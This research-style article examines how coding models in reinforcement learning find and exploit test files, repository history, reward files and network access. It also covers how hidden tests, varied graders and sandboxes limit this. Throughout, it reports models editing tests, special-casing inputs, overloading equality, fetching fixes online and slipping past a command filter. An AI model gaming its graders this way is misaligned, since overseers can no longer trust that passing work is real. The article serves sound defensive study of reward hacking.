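# Hiding test cases and grader internals from policies during reinforcement learning

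## How coding policies are graded and what they can see of the grader

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and updates to the model's parameters make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from tests, small programs that run the model's code and check whether it does what it should. Tests cost little to run and need no human reader, but they check only part of what a programmer means by working software, so a model can learn to pass them while leaving the software broken. The common name for this is reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Developers try to prevent it by hiding the tests, varying or combining the scoring programs, and isolating the machine on which the model works.

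### One bug, from report to update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that turns a situation into actions. In 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, discussed a bug from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. Trainers use similar tasks. In this one, a library's assertion, a line that halts the program when a stated condition is false, fails in some cases because keys and values overlap. The bug report suggests removing the duplicates.

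That setup goes back to *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from 12 popular Python projects, selected the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the test files, and ran the new tests with and without the rest of the change. They kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba describes a similar pipeline for training tasks. It separates the merged change into a fix and its tests, restores the repository to its state before the fix, packs it into a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs) and adds a script that returns pass or fail. The script has to fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code. According to *SWE-Universe* (2026), the paper on the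 pipeline, it must also actually run the code under test. An AI agent writes these scripts, and because it can take shortcuts too, a detector rejects superficial ones.

Then the policy starts work. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, set out the steps. The policy receives the bug report and the repository. At each step it writes down some reasoning and calls a tool, to look through the files, edit one or run a command, and it sees the output before it takes the next step. It stops when it submits or hits the step limit. The harness, meaning the program that runs all this, records the edits as a patch, applies the patch to the original repository and runs two sets of tests on the result: fail-to-pass tests, which reproduce the bug, and pass-to-pass tests, which check that nothing else broke. If U is the full set of tests, the reward is

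R = 1 if every test in U passes on the patched code, and R = 0 otherwise.

The original SWE-bench tasks average about 121 tests each, 9 of them fail-to-pass, and under this rule failing a single test earns the same reward as submitting nothing. A rollout is one whole attempt, from prompt to graded result. The grader is whatever turns a rollout into a reward. Here it is a test suite and a script, and on other tasks it is a judge model or a mixture.

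The last step is to update the policy's parameters. A common recipe runs the same task several times, compares the rewards, and shifts the parameters so that the tokens (word fragments) of passing rollouts become more probable and those of failing ones less probable. This rewards or penalizes each rollout as a whole. A rollout can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the code editor company Cursor's announcement of a coding model, calls the final reward a noisy signal for where something went wrong. By the same logic, if the policy read a test file on its way to a good fix, the update also reinforces reading the test file.

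OpenAI's o4-mini responded to the assertion bug by commenting out the assertion and submitting. CAISI lists this case among solutions that passed the tests without being a real fix. It is a false positive, meaning a wrong solution that the grader passes, and in training it reinforces the wrong behaviour. Training can also punish the right behaviour when the grader fails a correct solution, which is called a false negative. From here on, reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. A familiar form in coding is special-casing, which means writing code that recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected answers.

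### What reaches the policy

Leakage is any channel through which the answer or the grader reaches the policy. Test files are the obvious channel, and the policy nearly always sees some, because a repository comes with its old tests and running them is ordinary debugging. Visible tests are those the policy can read or run while it works. Hidden tests, also called held-out tests, count towards the reward, and the policy can neither read nor run them. SWE-bench tasks use both. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official procedure, in which the grading service takes a stored snapshot of the repository and applies both the model's patch and the developers' test patch. The tests for the bug are therefore added only at grading. Song and colleagues instead load all unit tests into the container images beforehand, so keeping tests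 hidden depends on where the files are stored and who can read them.

The second channel is the grading script, along with its settings and reward files. Settings files inside the repository decide which tests run and how long they may take, and *The Verification Horizon* counts editing them as tampering with the harness, as it does weakening assertions and rewriting expected outputs. In Harbor, a framework for running AI agents, the task format described in *Task Structure* has the test script finish by writing a number, typically 1 or 0, to a reward file, so a process that can write to that file can award itself a 1.

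Repository history can reveal the solution to a task rather than details of the grader. Benchmark builders restore a project to its state before a fix, but the version-control system may still hold the later commits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that the public containers of SWE-bench Pro can retain these commits, and that ordinary commands such as `git log -p` will print them. This differs from training-data contamination because the model doesn't need to have memorised the solution. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that used the history to find a fix for a bug in a library that removes malicious code from web pages. The harness had kept the project's full history. Before editing anything, the agent decided to look for the original fix, searched the history once for issue number 56 and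 opened the commit it found.

Competent programmers also read commit history, so legitimate use has to be distinguished carefully from leakage. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding agent, distinguishes them by date. It treats recovering code from before the bug appeared as legitimate, but counts it as a leak if the agent reads a commit made after the task's starting point that addresses the same issue and the same files.

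Leftover build files are harder to anticipate. Cursor makes some of its training tasks by deleting a feature from a working code base and asking the policy to write it again. In one task, the policy found a leftover type-checking cache, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. In a simpler case at CAISI, agents found a solution string in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible.

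A policy with network access can still find much of what was removed from its disk. CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 downloading the current version of the code it was supposed to fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes web search and local history as two routes to the same destination, so closing only one is not enough. When Cursor both sealed the history and restricted internet access, two models' scores on SWE-bench Pro fell sharply.

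Feedback on failed submissions is the last channel a designer controls directly. A failing test's message may reveal the expected answer. Even if the harness returns only "failed", a policy that is allowed another try can still search by elimination. Song and colleagues avoid this by ending the rollout when the policy submits.

### The reward is also a channel

A policy that reads none of these things still learns about the grader, because the update favours whatever scored well. For example, a task might ask for a function that turns durations such as "1h30m" into seconds, without mentioning the empty string, while a hidden test requires an error there. If three of eight rollouts happen to raise an error and pass, and the other five return zero and fail, the update makes raising an error more likely. Over enough tasks, the policy picks up the habits of the people who write such tests. Each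 pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, but a training run produces a great many of them, and if the trainer reuses a task, information about its tests accumulates.

This kind of selection acts on the ways a policy obtains answers as well as on the answers themselves. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the developers had removed the links to the online repository, along with branches and tags. In later stages, the policy learned to reconnect to GitHub or to fetch the history again with commands such as `git clone` and `curl`. According to the report, the agent learned this autonomously as its capability grew. For this to happen, some rollouts only need to use such a method by chance and pass.

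### Hidden tests, varied graders and sandboxes

Hiding tests mostly means keeping them out of the agent's environment until it has finished. Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, the authoring guide for a benchmark of command-line work, forbids task authors to put test scripts in the container image; the harness copies them in afterward. *FrogNano* reports that even when tests are withheld this way, some agents search the repository for their own issue number to try to find the test that the harness will add. They never find it because it is not there yet.

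Copying tests into the same container still leaves a weakness, because the tests run alongside whatever the policy left behind. CAISI saw o3 try to exploit this on SWE-bench Verified by adding a file that Python loads at start-up, to try to make the tests import a newer version of the library that was already fixed. It never worked there. Harbor (2026) offers a stricter option in which the verifier runs in a separate sandbox and receives only the files that the task author has named. However, the verifier then cannot inspect running processes or anything else that wasn't copied.

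A trainer can vary the checks that a policy has to satisfy. One way is to draw them at random, say 20 tests from a pool of 200 for each rollout, so that nobody can tell in advance which ones will count. A trusted reference program helps because it can supply the right answer for any fresh input. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, compares outputs with those of such a program, for example the database sqlite3. The trainer can also combine several graders and require a rollout to satisfy all or most of them. The Qwen Team pairs its tests with a monitor that reads the record of the rollout, including commands, network accesses and edits, and penalizes behavior such as searching for the original pull request. The team updates the monitor's list of suspicious patterns during training. To screen tasks, it also takes a majority vote over three or five verdicts from a judge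 model, a method that could score rollouts too.

A sandbox is the isolated machine or container in which the policy works, and its protections are limits on files, processes and the network. Harbor's format lets an author run the agent and the verifier as different operating-system users, which keeps the agent away from the reward file if permissions are set suitably. It also has a switch for internet access. Song and colleagues disable two history commands, git log and git show, but leave the network on because agents need to install packages. The vulnerability-patching benchmark by default replaces the repository's history with a single commit. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers judged a full network ban unreasonable and instead blocked any command that contains both a repository link and a word such as git, curl or wget, so commands that don't spell out both get through.

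These designs overlap. For example, a separate grading machine hides the tests and is also a sandbox boundary. Most serious training set-ups combine several measures.

### Two payoffs

A policy can gain from knowing about its grader in two quite different ways, and the duration function shows both. Say the policy can open the test file and sees that it checks "1h30m" and "45m". It writes a function that returns 5400 for the first, 2700 for the second and nothing sensible for any other input. The extra reward from using knowledge of the grader to pass without doing the task is the exploitation payoff. (Copying a leaked fix is a close relative: it too earns reward without the work, from knowledge of the answer.)

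Suppose the policy writes an honest, general function, but the task doesn't specify how to handle the empty string. Returning zero and raising an error would both be reasonable. If the hidden test checks for an error, a policy that guesses this passes, while one that returns zero fails with code that is no worse. The prediction payoff is the extra reward a policy gets, without cheating, from guessing what the grader checks where the task statement leaves it open.

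Real tasks often leave requirements unstated. SWE-bench issue texts average 195 words, for code bases of about 438,000 lines. *The Verification Horizon* shows a task whose entire instruction is "do-while loop" but whose tests also require support for a bitwise operator. In another task, a test expects an output message that includes the original programmer's typo. *Multi-step SWE* calls this an instruction–verifier mismatch and cites its frequency in the original SWE-bench, where annotators flagged 38.3% of sampled tasks for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that may reject valid solutions. The fix is to word tasks more carefully. Terminal-Bench requires the task text to name any files or variables that the tests use, and *Multi-step SWE* has reviewers confirm that every graded behaviour is either stated or follows from the reference.

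A policy can benefit from predicting how its grader will score its work, so it has reason to think about the grader even when it can't cheat. Grader-directed reasoning is reasoning about how the work will be scored rather than what the task requires. A policy is reward-seeking if its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The Qwen Team describes an agent that couldn't see its grader but hesitated over restoring a test file because the grader might have patched the tests or might be running its own.

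Hiding test inputs can clearly reduce the payoff from exploitation, because a policy needs those inputs to special-case them. But it doesn't close the gap between what the task text specifies and what the tests check. If the task doesn't specify how to handle an empty string but the tests check for a particular result, a policy that could have read the rule in the tests now has to guess it. Access to the tests therefore has two payoffs: exploiting the grader and learning unstated requirements. An evaluation of hidden tests, varied graders or sandboxes should establish which of these the design removes.

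## What theory says a hidden or varied grader removes

A simple probability model gives a rough estimate of how much hiding the tests affects special-casing. If a solution passes each hidden test independently with probability q, it passes all h hidden tests with probability q^h.

A policy could write code that returns stored answers for the examples in the task statement and "no" for every other input. If "no" is the right answer for 60% of inputs, q is 0.6, and the code passes ten hidden tests with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If the tests were visible, the policy could store every expected answer and pass each time. When the right answers are numbers or strings, a constant almost never matches, so a single hidden test usually catches the code.

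Code that does the real task but fails on one input in twenty, perhaps because the policy forgot about leap years, has a q of 0.95 and passes ten hidden tests about 60% of the time. Lowering that to 0.6% would take about 100 independent tests. Ten hidden tests therefore remove nearly all the reward for special-casing, but careless code like this still gets rewarded more often than not. If careful work takes more steps and sometimes runs into the step limit, careless work can even get more reward.

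### Tests that miss the same bugs

Independence is the weak assumption here, because tests for one task tend to resemble each other. If one test misses a bug, the others often miss it too. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) gives an approximate limit for correlated tests. If a single test detects an error with average probability p, and detections have an average correlation ρ, the detection rate levels off near 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ) however many tests the trainer adds. Since q = 1 − p, the chance of passing cannot fall below roughly q^(1/ρ). At ρ = 0.2, an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to about five independent ones. The standard formula for effective sample size, h / (1 + (h − 1)ρ), gives the same limit, and by that formula ten such tests are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

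| Hidden tests | Special-cased code (q = 0.6) passes | Careless code (q = 0.95) passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, independent | 0.6% | 60% |
| 100, independent | practically never | 0.6% |
| 10, correlation 0.2 | 16% | 83% |
| Any number, correlation 0.2 | at least 8% | at least 77% |

The formula simplifies by treating p and ρ as stable while the suite grows, but the paper's measured detection rates flatten as the formula predicts. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a paper on building test suites for training, describes a competition problem for which an existing method called AceCoder generated 16 tests. Some used extreme values, but none had an input size above 5, while another method produced inputs of size 100,000. All 16 tests therefore miss the same fault, a program too slow to be useful. AceCoder's language model must write each input together with the correct output, without a slow but reliable program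 to compute the answer, so it keeps to cases it can work out. A filter then discards many of the longer ones because they are more likely to contain mistakes.

One can look for such redundancy directly. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) runs a collection of wrong programs against a set of tests and records each program as a row in a matrix, with 0 for a test it passes and 1 for a test it fails. The paper uses this matrix to derive an upper bound on the number of tests needed to tell the error patterns apart. Two tests with identical columns catch the same programs, so the second adds nothing to the grader. The method detects redundancy only relative to the wrong programs in the collection, and a policy in training may well make errors that none of them contain.

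### The gain from guessing a convention

Even a perfect test suite leaves the prediction payoff in place, and its size is easy to work out. Let the task statement leave m conventions open (two for the empty string in the duration example), all equally likely as far as a reader can tell, and let the tests accept only one. An honest solver who picks among them at random passes 1/m of the time. A solver who guesses the test writer's habit passes with probability p. The prediction payoff is the difference:

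prediction payoff = p − 1/m

With two conventions and p = 0.8, the difference in pass rates is 0.3. One solver passes 80% of the time and the other 50%, although they write equally good code.

If the policy could read the tests, it would always pick the accepted convention and gain 1 − 1/m, or 0.5. Hiding the tests removes that certainty but leaves the gain of 0.3 from guessing well. The trainer can remove this remaining gain by adding a sentence to the problem statement ("raise an error on empty input") or by rewriting the test to accept either behaviour. Both solvers then pass, so knowing the test writer's habits gives no advantage.

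The advantage of guessing well compounds when a task has several gaps, as the annotators' complaints about SWE-bench suggest many do. With three independent gaps of two conventions each, the honest solver passes 12.5% of the time and the good guesser passes 51% of the time, about four times as often, compared with 1.6 times as often when there is one gap. Under training that compares rollouts on the same task, almost all of the reinforcement then goes to rollouts that guessed correctly.

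The random pick is a crude model of honest work, though, because competent programmers also have a sense of what users usually want. If an honest solver chooses the customary behaviour and the tests agree with custom 70% of the time, the advantage of studying the test writer shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. To that extent, predicting the grader and serving the user are the same skill. They require different skills when the tests contain an arbitrary requirement that a programmer couldn't work out by thinking about the user, such as the misspelled output message described in *The Verification Horizon*.

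### One grader at random, or several that must agree

Say a trainer has three graders, each of which passes 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong solutions that pass, errors independent | Wrong solutions that pass, errors coincide | Correct solutions that fail, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drawn at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must pass it | 2.8% | 10% | 2.8% |
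| All three must pass it | 0.1% | 10% | 27% |

Requiring all three graders to accept a solution cuts false positives a hundredfold if the graders err independently, but doesn't reduce them if all three accept the same wrong solutions. It also rejects more than a quarter of correct solutions if the graders' rejections are independent. Picking one grader at random leaves the error rate at the average of the three.

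The averaging follows from what training maximises. Write J₁(π), J₂(π) and J₃(π) for the average reward of policy π under each grader. If the trainer draws each grader a third of the time, and the policy can't tell which one it will face, its expected reward is

J(π) = ⅓J₁(π) + ⅓J₂(π) + ⅓J₃(π).

Drawing one of three graders uniformly at random gives the same expected reward as a single fixed grader that averages their scores. The draw only adds noise to individual rollouts, which training averages out. Suppose a trick always fools the first grader and never the others. With a random draw, it earns 1/3 on average, which beats honest work on any task that the policy solves less than a third of the time. The trick would earn nothing if all three graders had to pass the work. The draw has to stay secret until the work is finished, because a policy that recognises the grader in advance can use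 a different trick on each and earn full reward.

The same reasoning covers random draws of tests. If a trainer picks 20 tests from a pool of 200 and requires all 20 to pass, code that passes 180 of the 200 will be accepted about 11% of the time, whereas it would never be accepted if all 200 were required. Drawing tests at random saves computation and gives partial credit, but makes the grader more lenient. A policy that has learned only a few of the tests will still fail.

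The 0.1% in the table applies to wrong solutions produced before training. Training reinforces whatever passes, so if some kinds of wrong solution pass all three graders, they become more common, and the graders' errors shift from the independent column towards the coinciding one. Measuring how quickly this happens would take experiments with several graders.

### When a proxy can be hacked at all

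Both an average of graders and a unanimous panel remain proxies for good software. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders, that is, if some π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

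With J₁ as the true reward and J₂ as the proxy, moving from π′ to π raises the score and makes the work worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it can't be hacked, because no change that raises the score lowers the number of clean rooms. If it counts only the attic, it can be hacked, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out as long as together they don't outweigh any one thing it still counts. A test suite that checks only one of three equally important behaviours fails this condition, whether or not anyone can read it.

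The main theorem is stricter. If a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and two linear functions over a region with volume will rank some pair of points differently unless their contour lines are parallel. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score almost as high as possible, or only those that act almost deterministically, because those sets also have volume. For finite sets of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

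The definition does not refer to what the policy knows about the proxy. Removing the test file from the container rules out policies that read the file and act on it, but the theorem still applies to the environment that is left. Skalse and colleagues conclude by recommending limits on either the set of possible policies or the optimisation. A sandbox limits the set of policies. It rules out writing to the reward file or fetching the fix from the network, but it cannot rule out careless code, because writing code is the task.

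The reward for predicting what a grader expects can itself make the grader hackable. For example, suppose two solvers have never seen the tests. The first is honest and always writes sound code, but picks between two conventions at random. The second guesses the convention correctly 80% of the time, but writes sound code only 70% of the time. If guesses and soundness are independent and the tests catch all unsound code, the first passes 50% of the time and the second 56%, so the worse programmer scores higher on the proxy.

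Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts any misordered pair of policies, including pairs that training would never come across, and they suggest measures that weight such pairs by their likelihood or ignore small differences. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference policy, and counts that proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For a coding model, the question is whether training to the limit against the hidden suite would leave it writing worse software than before. A suite that rewards some guessing can still count as unhackable under this definition.

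### Economists on secret criteria

Economists have studied for decades whether an employer or examiner should keep the criteria secret. As early as 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus the exam would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared examinations with police patrols on a road and concluded that examiners should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard and keep them vaguer for more able ones. Suppose an examination covers 10 of the 40 topics on a syllabus, with one point for each. If the examiner keeps the choice secret, each topic is worth 0.25 points on average. A student who will learn a topic for an average of 0.2 points or more learns all 40. A student who needs at least 0.5 points learns none, but would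 learn the 10 examined topics if the examiner announced them.

The discouraged student has a counterpart in training. When a task is so hard that every rollout fails the hidden tests, all the rewards are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the task because there are no differences between rollouts to compare. But while the examiner in Lazear's model can only reveal or conceal which topics count, a trainer who sets coding tasks can state every required behaviour and still hide the inputs that check it.

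*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines whether secrecy stops people from concentrating on whatever is easiest. In its model, an agent has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The agent's disutility of effort is ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where e₁ is effort on the easier task, e₂ is effort on the other and λ > 1 is the relative difficulty of the harder task. The employer wants balanced effort. If pay is a known linear function of measured performance, no menu of contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks. Under the opaque scheme, a coin flip decides which task earns pay at rate β and which at the lower rate kβ, and the agent learns the result only after doing the work.

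This balances effort because the agent dislikes risk. Someone who works on one task alone does well or badly depending on the coin, and can insure against that by working on both. When the agent does both, the gap in effort is

e₁ − e₂ = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures risk aversion. Let the second task be 20% costlier (λ = 1.2), with β = 1 and k = 0, so that only one of the tasks pays. An agent with r = 2 puts about 0.26 units of effort into the cheap task and 0.17 into the other. At r = 0.4 the second figure drops to zero. A risk-neutral agent, with r = 0, treats the coin flip exactly like a known contract that pays the average rate on each task and does only the cheap one.

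A policy trained to maximise average reward corresponds to that risk-neutral agent, so this benefit of randomness doesn't carry over. Two more of the model's assumptions fail. Ederer and colleagues restrict pay to linear rules because people find complicated contracts hard to understand, but a trainer can program any rule. They note that with arbitrary rules available, a transparent contract could do better than the coin flip. They also discuss an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx (2001) in which each task simply succeeds or fails, as tests do. In that model, randomising wouldn't balance effort even for a risk-averse agent, but a reward that makes success on one task worth more when the other also succeeds would. Requiring every grader to pass the work is an extreme case of such a reward.

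These models build on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that agents shift effort from what is hard to measure to what is easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI systems and argues that some reward hacking is unavoidable whenever a grader checks only some of the aspects of quality that matter. It also claims that the share of these aspects a grader covers approaches zero as an agent gets more tools, because the number of aspects grows combinatorially while evaluation work grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. This second claim depends on the combinatorial growth, which the paper takes as an axiom. The first claim applies to hidden tests because a test suite checks the same aspects of a program whether or not the policy can see it.

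### Learning a hidden rule from its results

People also learn secret criteria by watching who passes. Strategic classification studies people who adjust their data to get a favourable decision, and researchers had usually assumed that these people know the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. In their model, a bank uses a rule f to approve loans. Applicants see earlier cases with their outcomes, infer an approximate rule f̂ and change their data at some cost to satisfy f̂. The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to f̂, minus its error rate when they respond to f. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Ghalme and colleagues were the first to show that this price can be positive, which means a bank can make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

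This happens because the bank expects applicants to embellish their data and sets its bar higher than it really needs, so even solvent applicants must adjust their data to qualify. Applicants adjust just enough to clear the bar they imagine, so many land near the boundary, where the bank's rule f and the applicants' estimate f̂ disagree. A small error in the estimate then affects a large group. Whenever secrecy changes an applicant's outcome, the bank rejects someone it would have approved under a published rule. Secrecy is certain to increase the bank's error rate if these applicants' share of the population exceeds twice the error rate its rule would have with full transparency.

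On simulated data, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants saw only a few cases. The increase leveled off at about 30 points once they saw around 100 cases, although their estimate of the rule was nearly perfect by about 30 cases. On 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, the increase fell from about 9 percentage points to about 4 when applicants saw 4,096 cases. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy reduced errors, so whether it helps or hurts accuracy depends on the population and the rule.

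In coding, a correct program that fails because of an unstated convention is like the solvent applicant whom the bank rejects. The rest of the analogy is looser. Applicants in the model change only how they look on paper, whereas a policy that tries to satisfy its tests may write better code. The bank also wrongly assumes that applicants know its rule. When Ghalme and colleagues let the bank know how applicants respond, it could again learn a nearly optimal rule. A trainer is closer to this better-informed bank because the trainer can read the rollouts.

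The single round of decisions with a fixed number of observed cases fits training least. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies repeated rounds in which people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight history gets. Compared with full transparency, hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), a factor of ten at γ = 0.9. Of the models, this one is the closest to training, because a policy's parameters are also a kind of running memory of past graders. However, the bound is for the worst case, and the paper leaves randomised rules as an open problem.

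Machine-learning competitions leak information in the same way. Organisers score entries on hidden data, but entrants who submit repeatedly begin to fit that data instead of the problem, as Blum and Hardt (2015) observe in *The Ladder*. Their remedy limits what the leaderboard reveals. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still succeeds because the published best score reveals too much, and proposes adding noise by computing the score on a random resample of the hidden data. Trainers have less room to limit information this way, because the reward that leaks information about the tests also teaches the policy to program.

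How much a policy can learn about hidden tests depends on the form of the reward. Suppose a suite has ten hidden yes-or-no answers. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a policy can flip one answer at a time and know all ten after eleven attempts. If the reward is all or nothing, it has 1,024 combinations to try. A run of a million rollouts spread over 50,000 tasks gives 20 attempts per task, and 20 blind guesses include the right combination about 2% of the time. Rewarding only complete success and seldom reusing a task therefore protects the contents of each suite quite well, even over millions of gradings.

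They don't protect what the suites have in common. If one task in ten depends on how to treat empty input, the same run contains 100,000 rollouts on such tasks, far more than the policy needs to learn that the test writers expect an error 80% of the time, so p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 over the run. Replacing the tests with fresh ones by the same writers, or by the same test-generating model, doesn't change p. Mixing writers with different habits lowers it. If half of them expect an error and half expect zero, p is 0.5, which removes the gain from guessing, but half of the correct solutions still fail.

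## Tests of agents with the grading code open, read-only or hidden

Researchers can check part of this theory without any further training by changing what a trained model may read or edit in the sandbox and counting how often it passes without doing the task. The counting is the hard part, because on an ordinary task both cheating and honest solutions pass.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

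Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by building tasks that have no honest solution. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the task statement. A one-off mutation changes a single expected value, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. A conflicting mutation keeps the original test and adds the wrong one, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

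ImpossibleBench ran each SWE-bench mutation against the developers' real fix and an empty patch, and discarded it if either passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks were not checked this way because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task statement. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. By default, agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures.

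Zhong and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on *ImpossibleBench*. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. On the conflicting version, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Models cheated much less on the short competition problems, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of the one-off ones.

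The agents cheated in four ways. The simplest was to edit the test, which accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also often used special-casing, operator overloading and stored state. Operator overloading here means changing what counts as "equal" for an object. When one test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose instances compare equal to any string. Sonnet 3.7 used stored state in one task, adding a counter so that the second of two identical calls returned a different value.

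### What changes when the tests are read-only or hidden

Zhong and colleagues then gave agents less access to the tests in the SWE-bench tasks. With read-only access, agents could still read the tests, but the harness undid any edits before scoring. This worked best against models such as Opus 4.1 that mostly cheat by editing tests. Agents could still use special-casing and operator overloading, which only require reading the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, unmutated tasks. Read-only access restored those scores.

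The near-zero figure partly follows from the method. An agent that has never seen the altered test has no reason to return 5 for f(2), and an agent facing a conflicting pair would have to guess the input and then write an object that equals two different values. Even a model strongly inclined to cheat would score close to zero under these conditions. The cheating rate counts only successes, so it does not distinguish an agent that looked for the tests and gave up from one that never looked.

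A few attempts passed even with the tests hidden. According to Zhong and colleagues, most of these seem to have been solutions written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests, so not every pass is a cheat. In one of their examples, the original test requires an error message to match the name of a missing attribute, and the added test requires it to match the name of the property that tried to access that attribute. An agent whose message included both names would pass both tests.

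The loss on the original tasks is harder to interpret. An agent without the tests can't debug against them or look up unstated conventions. Some of the lost passes may also have been cheats. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models screen successful transcripts from the original tasks with open tests, then read some of the flagged ones by hand and found that most of those were real cheating. Edited tests can't explain much of the loss, because read-only access restored the scores while undoing the edits. The experiment doesn't separate the other causes. Hiding the tests but adding every convention they check to the task statement would test whether missing conventions caused the loss.

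Some other changes reduced cheating while leaving the tests visible. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate only to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the prompt was already strict, giving models a formal way to flag the task for a human and stop reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Opus 4.1's much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback, however, raised average cheating from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

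Newer models still cheat on these tasks, and how much depends on what they have recently been doing. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, which cheated on 29% of them. They then gave it notes it had written over ten maintenance sessions in which the code was correct and the right repair was to update an out-of-date test. With these notes, Opus 4.8 cheated 74% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed. Editing tests was the most common method, so read-only tests would probably have blocked much of the cheating. The 29% isn't strictly comparable with Opus 4.1's 50%, because Liang and colleagues allowed longer runs.

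### Hidden suites that combine visible features

Impossible tasks leave open how agents behave when an honest solution exists. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 tasks that ask an agent to build a whole system, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a visible suite that checks features one at a time. A hidden suite then checks the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might need all of them in one query. The benchmark's measure is the gap

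Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and six other models in the open-source agent OpenCode. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements and chose which version to keep. Nearly all the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models that do better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had a gap. In Claude Code the gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on the outer program.

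Gaps also widened with the size of the system. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size is only a rough guide to the gap.

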